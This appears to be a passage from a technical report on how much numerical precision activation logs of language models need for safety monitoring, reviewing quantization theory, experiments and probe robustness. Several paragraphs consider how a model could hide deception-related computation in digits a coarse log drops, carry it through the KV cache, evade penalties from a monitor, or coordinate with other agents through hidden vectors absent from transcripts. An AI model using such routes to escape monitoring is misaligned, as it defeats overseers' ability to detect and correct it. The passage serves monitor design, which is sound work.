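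BF16 and FP32 are both constant precision in the strict sense, because neither gains bits as the input gets longer. Feng and colleagues treat FP32 as logarithmic because contexts run to about 100,000 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is only about 17. The theorems don't establish whether BF16 should be treated as constant or logarithmic, so the researchers tested both formats on small transformers with three or five layers. Accuracy on sums of two numbers stayed above 94% up to 32 digits in both formats. On sums of three binary numbers, BF16 accuracy fell sharply between 7 and 10 digits, while FP32 stayed near perfect. Llama-3.1-8B also lost nearly 20% of its accuracy on some sums of three numbers at 4 bits, but that test rounded the model's weights, not its activations.

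One more bit of precision can let a one-layer transformer perform a task it otherwise could not. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) show that for any $p$, a one-layer transformer with $p$-bit fixed-point arithmetic can check whether two strings of $2p-1$ bits are identical, but none with $p-1$ bits can do so from the same input encoding. They note that proving comparable limits for two layers seems far beyond current techniques.

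These results all concern compute precision. They show that removing digits from a computation can remove abilities, but they don't show whether a trained model keeps important information below the step size of a log.

### Counting by averaging

Fine digits can matter for innocent reasons, such as counting. Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over $n$ tokens and reads the value 1 from $k$ of them and 0 from the rest. Its output is $k/n$, so the outputs for neighbouring counts differ by $1/n$. There are $n+1$ possible counts, so telling them apart takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 10 for a context of 1,024 tokens, 17 for 100,000 and 20 for a million. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) gives this as one reason theorists commonly assume about $\log n$ bits of precision.

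A number format can fail here in two ways. It can lack the range to store the weight $1/n$, which then rounds to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, calculate that this happens beyond about 2,048 tokens in an 8-bit floating-point format but only beyond about $10^{42}$ tokens in BF16. The format can also lack the resolution to separate $k/n$ from $(k+1)/n$, which happens in BF16 with far fewer tokens. BF16 values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, so 599/1,024, 600/1,024 and 601/1,024 all round to 0.5859.

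Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, describe a one-layer transformer that computes MAJORITY from the sign of

$$\frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n} - \frac{1}{2n} - \frac{1}{2}$$

With 513 ones among 1,024 bits, the average is 0.50098 and the expression equals +0.00049, so the model correctly answers "yes". If the model rounds the average to BF16 before subtracting, the average becomes 0.5, the expression equals −0.00049, and the answer is wrong.

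The model can avoid this error by representing the input differently. If each 1 contributes +½ and each 0 contributes −½, the average is 1/1,024, which BF16 stores exactly, and the difference that decides the answer is now in the leading digit. A per-token INT4 log with a step of 0.571 would still round the average to zero, dropping even that leading digit, and would lose the answer if the model kept it only in that coordinate.

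Language models may not count this precisely in practice. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to count the ones in sequences of growing length. Its errors grew quickly and its answers clustered at 100, which suggests that it was estimating. They also prove that repeating a sequence's last token changes the final vector less and less as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. Once the change is too small for BF16 to represent, the model has to predict the same next token with or without the repetition. A log at compute precision then loses nothing, because the model has already lost the distinction.

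### The cost of acting on a small digit

To affect a decision, a small difference has to grow until it is comparable with the other quantities that influence the output. Take a coordinate between 1 and 2, and a signal in the digit $k$ bits below the leading one, with size $2^{-k}$. Let $\eta$ be the rounding error already in the coordinate. Later layers have to multiply the signal by about $2^k$, and they multiply the error too:

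$$2^k\,(2^{-k} + \eta) = 1 + 2^k \eta$$

In BF16, $\eta$ can be as large as 1/256. For a signal four bits down, a gain of 16 raises this to an error of at most 1/16, which is harmless. For a signal eight bits down, the gain is 256 and the error can be as large as the signal. Amplification never improves the signal-to-noise ratio, so the model can use only digits above its own noise.

The same reasoning applies to a feature spread over many coordinates, with the feature's total size in place of a single digit. In the earlier example with a crest factor of 4, an INT4 log adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.165 along any direction. If the coordinates are roughly Gaussian, rounding the same vector to BF16 adds about 0.0017, around a hundred times less. The model can use a feature whose size lies between those two figures, but the feature is hard to read in the log. For an INT8 log, with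 noise of 0.009, the range is much narrower, because the log is only about five times noisier than BF16. These figures count a single rounding, but a forward pass rounds many times, and in deployed systems the order of additions also varies, so the real gap is smaller.

Suppose a feature in this range separates two cases by 0.02, while ordinary features separate them by 2. Later layers must amplify it 100 times to make it equally influential. That takes large weights along one direction, or several layers that each amplify a little, and it also amplifies any other feature that overlaps with that direction. Learning to do this has no advantage if training can make the feature larger to begin with.

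A decision needs much less gain when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, because a tiny difference can then determine which one the model picks. But rounding noise can also flip that choice, so a mechanism that depended on near ties would be unreliable.

### Trained transformers and sensitive functions

Evidence on whether training produces such amplification comes mainly from work on *sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually. PARITY has the maximum sensitivity, $n$, on every input. MAJORITY has an average sensitivity of about $\sqrt{n}$, because most inputs are not close to a tie. FIRST, which returns the first bit, has a sensitivity of 1.

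Fine digits matter here too because attention averages. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) start from earlier proofs that, in a transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one input bit changes the output at any other position by only O(1/n). Layer normalisation can magnify such a difference. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and multiplies the result by $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This factor is large when the coordinates are nearly equal.

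They define the *blowup* as the product, over all layers, of one plus the largest such factor, and prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{Blowup}^2] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention heads and $C$ grows with the size of the weights. The right-hand side stays small for MAJORITY and FIRST, but for PARITY it grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, so either the weights or the amplification must keep growing as the input gets longer.

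A second theorem shows that this amplification makes a model fragile. If a transformer computes PARITY and its width is more than 12 times its depth, even a tiny random change to its weights will ruin its answers on long enough inputs. In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, this fragility grew steadily with length for PARITY and was orders of magnitude lower for MAJORITY and FIRST. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the input–output table of random 10-bit functions, the models learned functions that were less sensitive than the originals.

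Other work supports the pattern. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) finds that transformers learn functions of much lower sensitivity than LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, do, even when both fit the training data. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a study that extends the link between low sensitivity and robustness beyond strings of bits. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), the bias can stop transformers learning a function from noisy inputs, even when those inputs would in principle reveal it. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that, on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some strings on which no single bit flip changes its output. In their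 experiments, the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training.

This evidence is indirect, because the studies flip input bits rather than alter digits of activations. The main theorems also concern very long inputs, and they concern encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Most language models are decoders, which attend only to earlier tokens.

Low average sensitivity doesn't rule out a backdoor, either. A function that returns 1 only when 20 particular bits are all 1 has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004, because nearly every input is more than one bit away from the trigger. Transformers learn functions of a few tokens well, since attention can concentrate on those tokens instead of averaging over the whole context, which keeps the signal close to full size. This is fairly good news for a monitor, because the bias toward low sensitivity allows a rare trigger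 but doesn't push training to represent it in tiny digits.

### When amplification is cheap

Normalisation can in principle supply all the amplification a model needs. Kövér and colleagues show that when $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the total amplification over $L$ layers is at most $(1+1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})^L$. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, a common setting, the limit is about 317 per layer and about $10^{80}$ over 32 layers, which is too high to rule out anything of practical interest. The obstacle is that normalisation rescales the whole vector. To magnify one small difference relative to everything else in the vector, the model must first cancel the larger contents, and the residual stream normally holds a lot of them.

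Depth offers another route. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that one layer cannot compute PARITY but that four layers can, with ordinary softmax attention and no normalisation. Their construction assumes exact real numbers, so it shows what depth can do without rounding. Depth also lets a model spread the gain across layers. Seven layers that each double a signal amplify it by a factor of 128. A few neurons can then threshold the noisy result to a clean 0 or 1, which stops the noise from growing further.

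*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows with log n, where n is the input length, can solve problems that fixed-depth ones probably cannot, but its constructions still need at least a constant multiple of log n bits of precision. One reason is that these models store a number $z$ as two coordinates, proportional to $z/\sqrt{z^2+1}$ and $1/\sqrt{z^2+1}$. Between $z$ = 1,000 and $z$ = 1,001, the second coordinate changes by about one part in a thousand, which is finer than the spacing of BF16 values.

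The third exception is training that rewards fine distinctions. Enough training can overcome the bias towards low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to compute PARITY on 25 bits, and the loss dropped suddenly just as fragility rose. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which standard networks learned the parity of a few chosen bits after a long period with no visible progress in the loss. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to compare strings and found that accuracy fell as they reduced precision. Researchers have also deliberately built models that behave differently once quantized. A developer could create a similar pressure by accident. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor detects something in a coarse log, the model could avoid the penalty by representing it in digits the log lacks.

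### Where fine digits persist

Within one forward pass, a fine digit survives in the residual stream until its coordinate grows large enough for rounding to remove it. If a BF16 coordinate is 300, where neighbouring values are 2 apart, adding 0.5 leaves it unchanged. A small signal therefore lasts longer in coordinates that stay small, and a later layer can still use it in other coordinates if it reads them before they grow.

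Fine digits can persist from one token to later ones only through the KV cache. Each key and value is a weighted sum of coordinates from the residual stream, so a model with suitable weights could amplify a faint direction as it writes to the cache. Later tokens could then read the result for as long as the cache exists. A log that keeps 4-bit residual vectors while the model computes with a BF16 cache would miss some of this information. If the serving software quantizes the cache, a log of the quantized cache would contain everything later tokens could read from it.

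In the formal description by Li and colleagues, each new token is a function of the tokens before it, and the cache only saves the model from recomputing the intermediate steps. The cache therefore does not give the model a private memory independent of the text. Apart from numerical noise, the tokens, weights and settings together determine every digit of every activation, including the digits the log drops.

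A model could compute something relevant to deception in digits that a coarse log drops, and carry the result forward in the cache. But to reliably change what the model writes, that result has to become large somewhere before the final scores. A coarse log of that layer would probably show the amplified result, though not necessarily where it came from. A log of a single middle layer could miss it if the amplification happens later. The choice of layers to record may therefore matter as much as the number of bits to keep.

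### Coordination between models

When agents exchange only text, the receiver computes new activations from the tokens the sender sampled. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits, while a single BF16 residual vector occupies 65,536 bits. If two different activations in the sender lead to the same text, the receiver gets no information about the difference.

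When models communicate only through text, a fine digit in one can influence another only by changing which tokens the first one writes. A complete text log records those tokens exactly, even if the activation log is coarse or missing, so it contains everything that passed between the models. The models might still coordinate through wording whose significance a human reader overlooks, and finer activation records might then help explain why the sender chose those words.

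The argument no longer holds if agents exchange hidden vectors or KV caches directly, because the receiver then gets the sender's digits without any sampling in between. A transcript would not contain this message, and a 4-bit copy could omit digits that affect what the receiver does. A monitor would need to store the message in its original format to have a full record.

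## Experiments that round activations inside a running model

If training favours models that don't depend on very fine digits, rounding a model's activations partway through its computation should barely change its output. Researchers mostly round activations to make models cheaper to run, but replacing an activation $X$ with its rounded version $Q(X)$ and running the remaining layers on the result also tests whether the model uses the digits that a log would drop. Rounding to eight bits usually does little harm. At four bits, the harm depends mainly on how the quantizer handles outliers, and even well-tuned quantizers make small models noticeably worse at recalling facts.

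### Rounding the residual stream at one layer

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) ran the experiment that most resembles an activation log, in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They used the per-token quantizer to round the residual stream at a single layer and left everything else at full precision. They repeated the test at three depths in 12 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

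The tasks used to measure the damage are built from random tokens, so a model can't solve them by guessing plausible text. In the copying task, a token appears a second time and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the retrieval task, the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to give the value for one key. The table shows the share of full-precision accuracy that remained, as a median over four models from different families.

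| Bits | Copying, plain | Retrieval, plain | Copying, rotated | Retrieval, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 0.272 | 0.997 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.694 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.009 |

Plain rounding to three bits destroys the model's ability to copy, but rotating the activations before rounding them to three bits leaves it almost intact.

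The results behind the medians vary widely between models. With plain 4-bit rounding, GPT-2 kept 0.926 of its copying accuracy and Pythia-1.4B kept 0.014. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model tested separately, kept 0.983 at three bits without rotation and collapsed only at two bits.

### Deleted signal and random noise

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether the large size of a 3-bit quantizer's errors was enough to destroy copying. They added Gaussian noise with the same power as the rounding error in each coordinate. The models kept 0.681 of their copying accuracy with this noise, compared with 0.001 under real rounding.

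In a second control, the researchers kept the exact size of every rounding error and randomised only the signs. The models kept 0.695, almost the same as with Gaussian noise. The extra harm therefore came from the pattern of signs across coordinates. Accuracy recovered gradually as the researchers randomised a larger share of the signs.

Rounding sets every value in the deadzone to zero, which explains the pattern. Suppose the step is 1 and the coordinate is 0.3. Real rounding always stores 0. If the error is given a random sign, it is −0.3 or +0.3, so the value becomes 0 or 0.6 with equal odds and still averages 0.3. A later layer that adds up thousands of such coordinates gets roughly the right total, because the excesses and shortfalls cancel. Real rounding produces only shortfalls, so that part of the signal disappears. Rounding also lowers the average strength of SAE features, while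 noise of the same size raises it.

The number of coordinates that share a step size matters as much as the number of bits. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu used a single step size for all the tokens in a batch, even 8-bit rounding reduced copying accuracy to zero, partly because the first token of a sequence often has an enormous activation, which sets the step size for every other token. Rotation restored accuracy to 0.997. With a separate step size for each coordinate, 4-bit rounding did no more harm than noise of the same size.

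They also tried giving more bits to the most important directions, as the theory of weighted distortion suggests. They measured how sensitive the loss was to each direction, then stored the most sensitive ones at eight bits and the rest at two, for an average of four. This kept only 0.109 of copying accuracy, far less than plain 4-bit rounding, and protecting randomly chosen directions kept almost as much, 0.098. The loss estimates were therefore a poor guide to which directions mattered for copying, and rotation, which doesn't use them, worked far better.

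### Rounding every layer to four bits

Low-precision deployments round the inputs to every linear layer (each multiplication by a weight matrix). Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded these inputs to four bits in four models with up to about four billion parameters, and kept the weights at full precision. Before rounding, they rotated the activations with QuaRot, a published method that uses scaled Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal matrices whose entries differ only in sign.

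They also tuned how much to clip. A quantizer can set its step size from 70% of the largest value, for example. It then reduces the few values above that limit to its top level and rounds the rest on a finer grid.

The usual measure of damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between eight equally likely tokens. The researchers compared perplexity with accuracy on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of questions that the model has to answer without any reference text.

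| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy | NQ-Open accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 | 0.562 → 0.503 | 0.215 → 0.182 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 | 0.355 → 0.296 | 0.144 → 0.113 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 | 0.534 → 0.459 | 0.180 → 0.160 |
| Qwen3-4B, full rotation | 7.90 → 8.67 | 0.473 → 0.411 | 0.224 → 0.173 |
| Qwen3-4B, rotation in blocks | 7.90 → 10.29 | 0.473 → 0.349 | 0.224 → 0.141 |

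In the first four rows, perplexity rises by 6–16% and closed-book accuracy falls by 10–23%. On CoQA, where a short passage contains the answer, the score falls by at most 6% with the same settings. When two quantizers are compared on the same model, perplexity still ranks them in the same order as the closed-book losses in 33 of 34 pairs, but it understates the harm they do.

The losses fell mostly on obscure facts. For each question a model answered correctly at full precision, the researchers counted how many of the other three models could also answer it. At its best 4-bit setting, each model lost 43–51% of the questions that no other model could answer. Three of the four lost only 6–9% of the questions that all the others could answer, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%. The pattern held among questions that a model had answered with similar confidence, and each additional model that could answer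 a question roughly halved the odds of losing it, so lower confidence in obscure answers does not fully explain the losses.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe this as removing knowledge. But the weights had not changed, so the facts were still in the model and the rounding error stopped it from recalling them. Their controls suggest that obscure facts are fragile under any disturbance. On Llama-3.2-3B without clipping, real rounding lost 227 of the 777 questions the model had answered, and the same errors with random signs lost 242. Gaussian noise of equal total power lost 506, at nearly the same perplexity. After a full rotation, the signs of the errors no longer matter, and there is no evidence that the lost answers depended on a particular pattern in the low digits.

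These figures also overstate what a log would lose, because each layer here rounds inputs that earlier rounding has already distorted, while a log rounds each recorded vector once. In the earlier experiment on the residual stream, rotated 4-bit rounding kept 0.949 of retrieval accuracy when applied at one layer, but only 0.534 when applied at that layer and all later ones.

### Outliers and the limits of rotation

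The worst outliers occur inside the MLP step. Its last operation, the *down-projection*, turns the activations of thousands of neurons back into a vector for the residual stream. Without rotation, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found mean crest factors of 27 to 47 for its inputs. At four bits, 93–98% of the input values rounded to zero, and these zeroed values had carried 19–31% of the vector's energy (the sum of its squared values). When all layers were rounded this way, the models stopped working, and perplexity rose from below 9 to 142 on Llama-3.2-3B and to 35,162 on Qwen3-1.7B.

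After a full rotation, the crest factor fell to between 3.5 and 3.9. About a fifth of the values still rounded to zero, but they carried only 0.5% of the energy. In a Gaussian vector with a crest factor of 4, about 22% of the values would round to zero, and they would carry 0.6% of the energy, so rotated activations nearly meet the theory's assumptions. The total error power in the fully rotated inputs was 2.1–2.6% of the signal power, which also fits the noise formula.

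Rotating activations in separate blocks shrinks outliers less than rotating them across the full width. QuaRot's code cannot build a Hadamard matrix for at least one width in 10 of the 42 popular open models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu checked. One example is the down-projection in Qwen3-4B, which takes 9,728 inputs, and the obvious workaround is to rotate these as 19 blocks of 512. A Hadamard rotation of width $d$ divides a lone outlier by $\sqrt{d}$ as it spreads it, so the blocks shrink an outlier by a factor of 23, while a full-width rotation would shrink it by 99.

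With blocks, the crest factor stayed at 7.0 and rounding deleted 4.0% of the energy. The researchers then built a full-width rotation from two smaller Hadamard matrices, which reduced the loss on TriviaQA from 0.112 to 0.060 on average over three random rotations. The same change made no measurable difference on Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose block-rotated inputs already had a crest factor close to 4. An engineer can therefore measure the crest factor after rotation to see whether a better rotation is likely to help, although something important may still be missing even when the crest factor is low.

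Even a full rotation can fail. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, found that it increased the 4-bit error at two down-projections of LLaMA2-7B, where a few tokens have activations above 1,000. These layers take 11,008 inputs. Suppose one input is 1,000 and the rest are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1:

- The rotation turns the outlier into +9.53 or −9.53 in every coordinate. The small values add a scatter of up to about 0.4, so the largest coordinate is about 9.93.
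- The 4-bit step is 9.93/7, or 1.42. Nearly every coordinate rounds to +9.93 or −9.93.
- Undoing the rotation gives an outlier of about 1,042 and almost nothing of the small values.

Plain rounding would have lost the small values too, but it would have stored the outlier exactly.

There are at least two ways to avoid this. One is to shrink the largest coordinates before rotating and enlarge the matching weights to compensate. Another is to store the outliers' shared part separately. Large outliers in different tokens and layers lie along nearly the same direction, so *OffQ* (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation that turns this direction into an equal offset in every coordinate of a group, and the quantizer stores that offset separately. In the example, all the coordinates would then lie between about 9.13 and 9.93. Sixteen levels spread over that range are only 0.053 apart,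 which is fine enough to keep much of the small values.

A log could use the same trick, but it would have to store a few offsets per token. Its designer would first have to measure the model's outliers, because current methods for quantizing activations still rely on assumptions about outliers drawn from LLaMA-style models released before 2024 (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

### Other results at four and eight bits

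Most published tests round the weights as well as the activations, which makes it harder to tell what effect rounding the activations had. *ConQuR* (Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri, 2026), for example, compared several rotation methods on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. At full precision, Llama-3-70B averaged 72.7% on nine reasoning and language tasks. With 4-bit weights and activations, it averaged 57.5% under QuaRot's fixed rotation and 68.2% under the best of the rotations fitted to the model's activations. The choice of rotation mattered less on Llama-3-8B, which averaged 66.0% at full precision, 61.1% with QuaRot and 62.5% with the best alternative.

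Thrash and colleagues also repeated the tests with the KV cache at four bits, which lowered no average by more than 1.3 points. But these tasks mostly have short prompts, and the 4-bit cache used a separate step size for each group of 128 values.

Weight rounding can account for a large part of the damage. *SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) compared two ways of rounding the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, using QuaRot and 4-bit weights, activations and cache in both cases. The model's average score on six tasks fell from 73.1% to 60.7% when each weight was rounded to the nearest level, but only to 65.7% with GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error.

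A good rotation can be computed quickly. *Outlier Smoothing with Closed-Form Rotations for W4A4 Large Language Model Quantization* (Xiao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) derives rotations from formulas instead of training them, and quantizes a model with 13 billion parameters in 37 seconds.

Models do better at eight bits, but their performance can still drop. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded both weights and activations to eight bits using SmoothQuant, which shifts outliers from the activations into the weights. Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy was unchanged, but its perplexity rose by 11%. Pythia-1.4B's perplexity rose by about 4%, and its copying accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

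### Models that already compute in low precision

Some developers train models with rounded activations from the start. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, most of the large matrix multiplications in training used FP8. Each token's input to those multiplications had a separate scale for every 128 coordinates. In trials on smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a BF16 run.

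An FP8 log of such a layer's rounded inputs and their scales loses no information, as with the small networks that Lorenzen and colleagues quantized during training.

DeepSeek used FP8 for only part of the model. It kept the embeddings, the attention calculation, the normalisation steps, the output layer and the component that routes tokens between experts (alternative MLPs) in BF16 or FP32. The FP8 multiplications also output BF16 or FP32 values, which the model adds to the residual stream. An FP8 copy of the residual stream would therefore drop digits that later layers can still use.

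NVIDIA went further in its 2025 paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, which describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with 4-bit multiplications. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while a version trained in FP8 scored 62.62%. About a sixth of the 4-bit model's linear layers stayed in BF16, along with the attention calculation. The result shows that a model can learn to work without fine digits in most of its multiplications, but a model trained in BF16 may still depend on them.

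A "4-bit model" may not have 4-bit activations. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in about four bits each but normally compute with BF16 activations. To log a tensor at the precision the model computes in, an engineer has to check that tensor's format.

### Rounding weights can undo unlearning

Rounding a model's weights can bring back knowledge that safety researchers have tried to remove through *unlearning*, which is further training that targets particular knowledge, such as copyrighted text or private data. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) showed this effect. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models still held 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision. Rounding the weights to four bits raised that average to 83%.

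They attribute this to how little these methods change each weight. If the levels are 0.01 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0289, both values round to 0.03, and the rounded model is unchanged. They propose making larger changes, confined to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge, so that the changes survive rounding.

This is evidence that small differences in weights can control important behaviour, but it is weak evidence about activations. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rounding them changes the model and affects everything it does. It computes new activations for every token, and rounding a log of them leaves the model unchanged.

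Rounding the weights adds to the damage from rounding the activations. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu added 4-bit weights to their tuned 4-bit activations, the TriviaQA loss on Llama-3.2-3B grew from 0.059 to 0.133. The weight format also matters for recomputing activations later, because a 4-bit copy of the weights would produce different activations.

### Regions where small changes have little effect

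Another way to measure how much precision a model needs is to move an activation gradually and watch for the point where the output changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts, with activations $A$ and $B$ for the last token after the first layer. They ran the rest of the model on blends of the two,

$$A + \alpha(B - A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

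and measured how far the final residual vector moved from its original position.

For unrelated prompts, the curve of distance against $\alpha$ was flat near both ends and rose sharply in between, whereas a model that responded evenly would give a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains *stable regions*, within which small changes barely affect the output. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. Models with random weights showed no such regions, so training produces them. In the smallest model tested, pairs of prompts with similar meanings gave curves closer to a straight line, which the researchers take as a sign that both activations lay in the same region.

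They used models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with up to seven billion parameters, and saw similar behaviour in several others but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found flat regions in six newer models, including Gemma-2-9B. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) describes the same effect, in which little changes along most of the path between two inputs before a sudden shift.

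The newer experiments also show that the tolerance depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned an early activation toward a chosen direction, without changing its length, until the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. Some directions came from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as gender or wealth. They compared each concept direction with mixtures of two, and fitted the angles at which the response crossed the threshold to

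$$\left(\frac{s_1}{t_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s_2}{t_2}\right)^p = 1$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the change along the two directions, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the sizes that would reach the threshold along each direction alone. If only the overall size of the change mattered, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, $p$ would be 2. It was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concept directions. For two concepts to which the model is equally sensitive, an even mixture therefore has to be about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect.

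That difference is small but consistent with a theory that networks suppress interference between features while letting the features through. For a log, this means random rounding error may be less harmful to the model than an equally large error along a meaningful direction. Such results depend heavily on the choice of comparison. An earlier study of GPT-2 found that moving toward another real activation changed the output more than moving toward a synthetic one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) attributes most of that gap to the move also subtracting part of the original activation.

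Stable regions help explain why models tolerate some rounding, but even a tiny error can matter if it pushes an activation near a boundary across it. Obscure facts might be fragile because the activations that retrieve them lie close to such boundaries, though none of these experiments tested this. Janiak and colleagues measured only the output at the token they had altered. A change that had no effect there could still affect later tokens through the KV cache.

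### What damage proves and what benchmarks miss

When a researcher rounds an activation and changes nothing else, any change in behaviour proves that the model was using the remainder $R = X - Q(X)$. The collapse of copying at three bits is therefore firm evidence that models use information that a coarse, unrotated log would delete. It isn't evidence of hidden computation in the last digits, because the deleted values were small only compared with an outlier and together made up a large part of the signal.

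Even when rounding damages the model's behaviour, the rounded vector may still contain the information needed to predict that behaviour. A probe refitted to rounded vectors might recover information that the later layers could not use.

Good benchmark scores, however, are weak evidence that nothing was lost, partly because a model can lose some correct answers and gain others. With their best 4-bit settings, the models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested each lost 139–164 correct closed-book answers and gained 44–58, so the change in the total understated how many answers had changed. The choice of task matters even more. They compared two quantized versions of Qwen3-1.7B with similar perplexity, one at six bits without rotation and one at four bits with rotation. The unrotated version scored only 1.5 points lower on a set of commonsense tasks, but 25 points lower on questions about a long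 document.

Changes to rare behaviour are harder still to rule out. If rounding changes none of the answers to 1,000 questions, the true rate of change could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A backdoor triggered by one prompt in a million would have only a 0.1% chance of appearing in such a test. None of these experiments included deceptive models or backdoors, so they don't establish how much precision such behaviour needs. To test that, researchers could take a model with a known backdoor, round its activations on the prompts that trigger it, and check whether the model still behaves the same way.

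## Experiments on probes and features at reduced precision

Tools that read a model's activations may stop working after the model is quantized, even if it answers benchmark questions as well as before. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested these tools on quantized models. Most probes kept working, but many SAE features changed. Nearly all of the studies rounded the model itself and then read its activations in a 16- or 32-bit format, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of rounding logged activations.

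### Safety probes on quantized models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and tested them again after twelve kinds of change to the model. The probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests that a model should refuse. Each reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers.

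Duan trained five versions of every probe on different subsets of the data. The study has 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, probe version, layer and change. Duan counts a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and treats a probe as unusable if its AUC ends up below 0.70.

| Change to the model | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
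| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The first three rows are quantization methods, which together produced large drops in 16 of 840 cells (1.9%). The last three rows are forms of fine-tuning. LoRA trains small matrices that add to the model's weights, and QLoRA does the same with the model's weights stored in NF4, a 4-bit format whose levels are closer together near zero.

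Most of the signal remained even after fine-tuning. Duan trained new probes on the changed model's activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the performance that the frozen probe had lost. The information had moved to a direction that the frozen probe did not measure.

NF4, GPTQ and AWQ round only the weights. W8A8 and INT8 also round the activations that enter each matrix multiplication to eight bits, except that INT8 keeps a few outlier coordinates at higher precision. So 360 of the 840 quantization cells involve rounded activations, and none rounds them below eight bits. Even in those 360 cells, the residual stream that the probe reads normally stays in a 16-bit format. The study therefore shows that probes tolerate the small changes that quantization makes to a model's computation, but it does not directly test them on rounded vectors.

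### One threshold and few false alarms

AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses one, and it usually has to keep false alarms rare. For Gaussian scores with gap $g$ and spread $s$, as in the earlier AUC formula, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless examples catches this share of harmful ones:

$$\text{recall} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s} - 2.33\right)$$

The weak feature in the earlier theoretical example has a gap of four spreads, so at a 1% false positive rate its probe catches 95% of harmful examples on unrounded activations. In an INT8 log where an outlier of 30 sets the step size, the probe catches only 52% at the same false positive rate, although its AUC is still 0.95.

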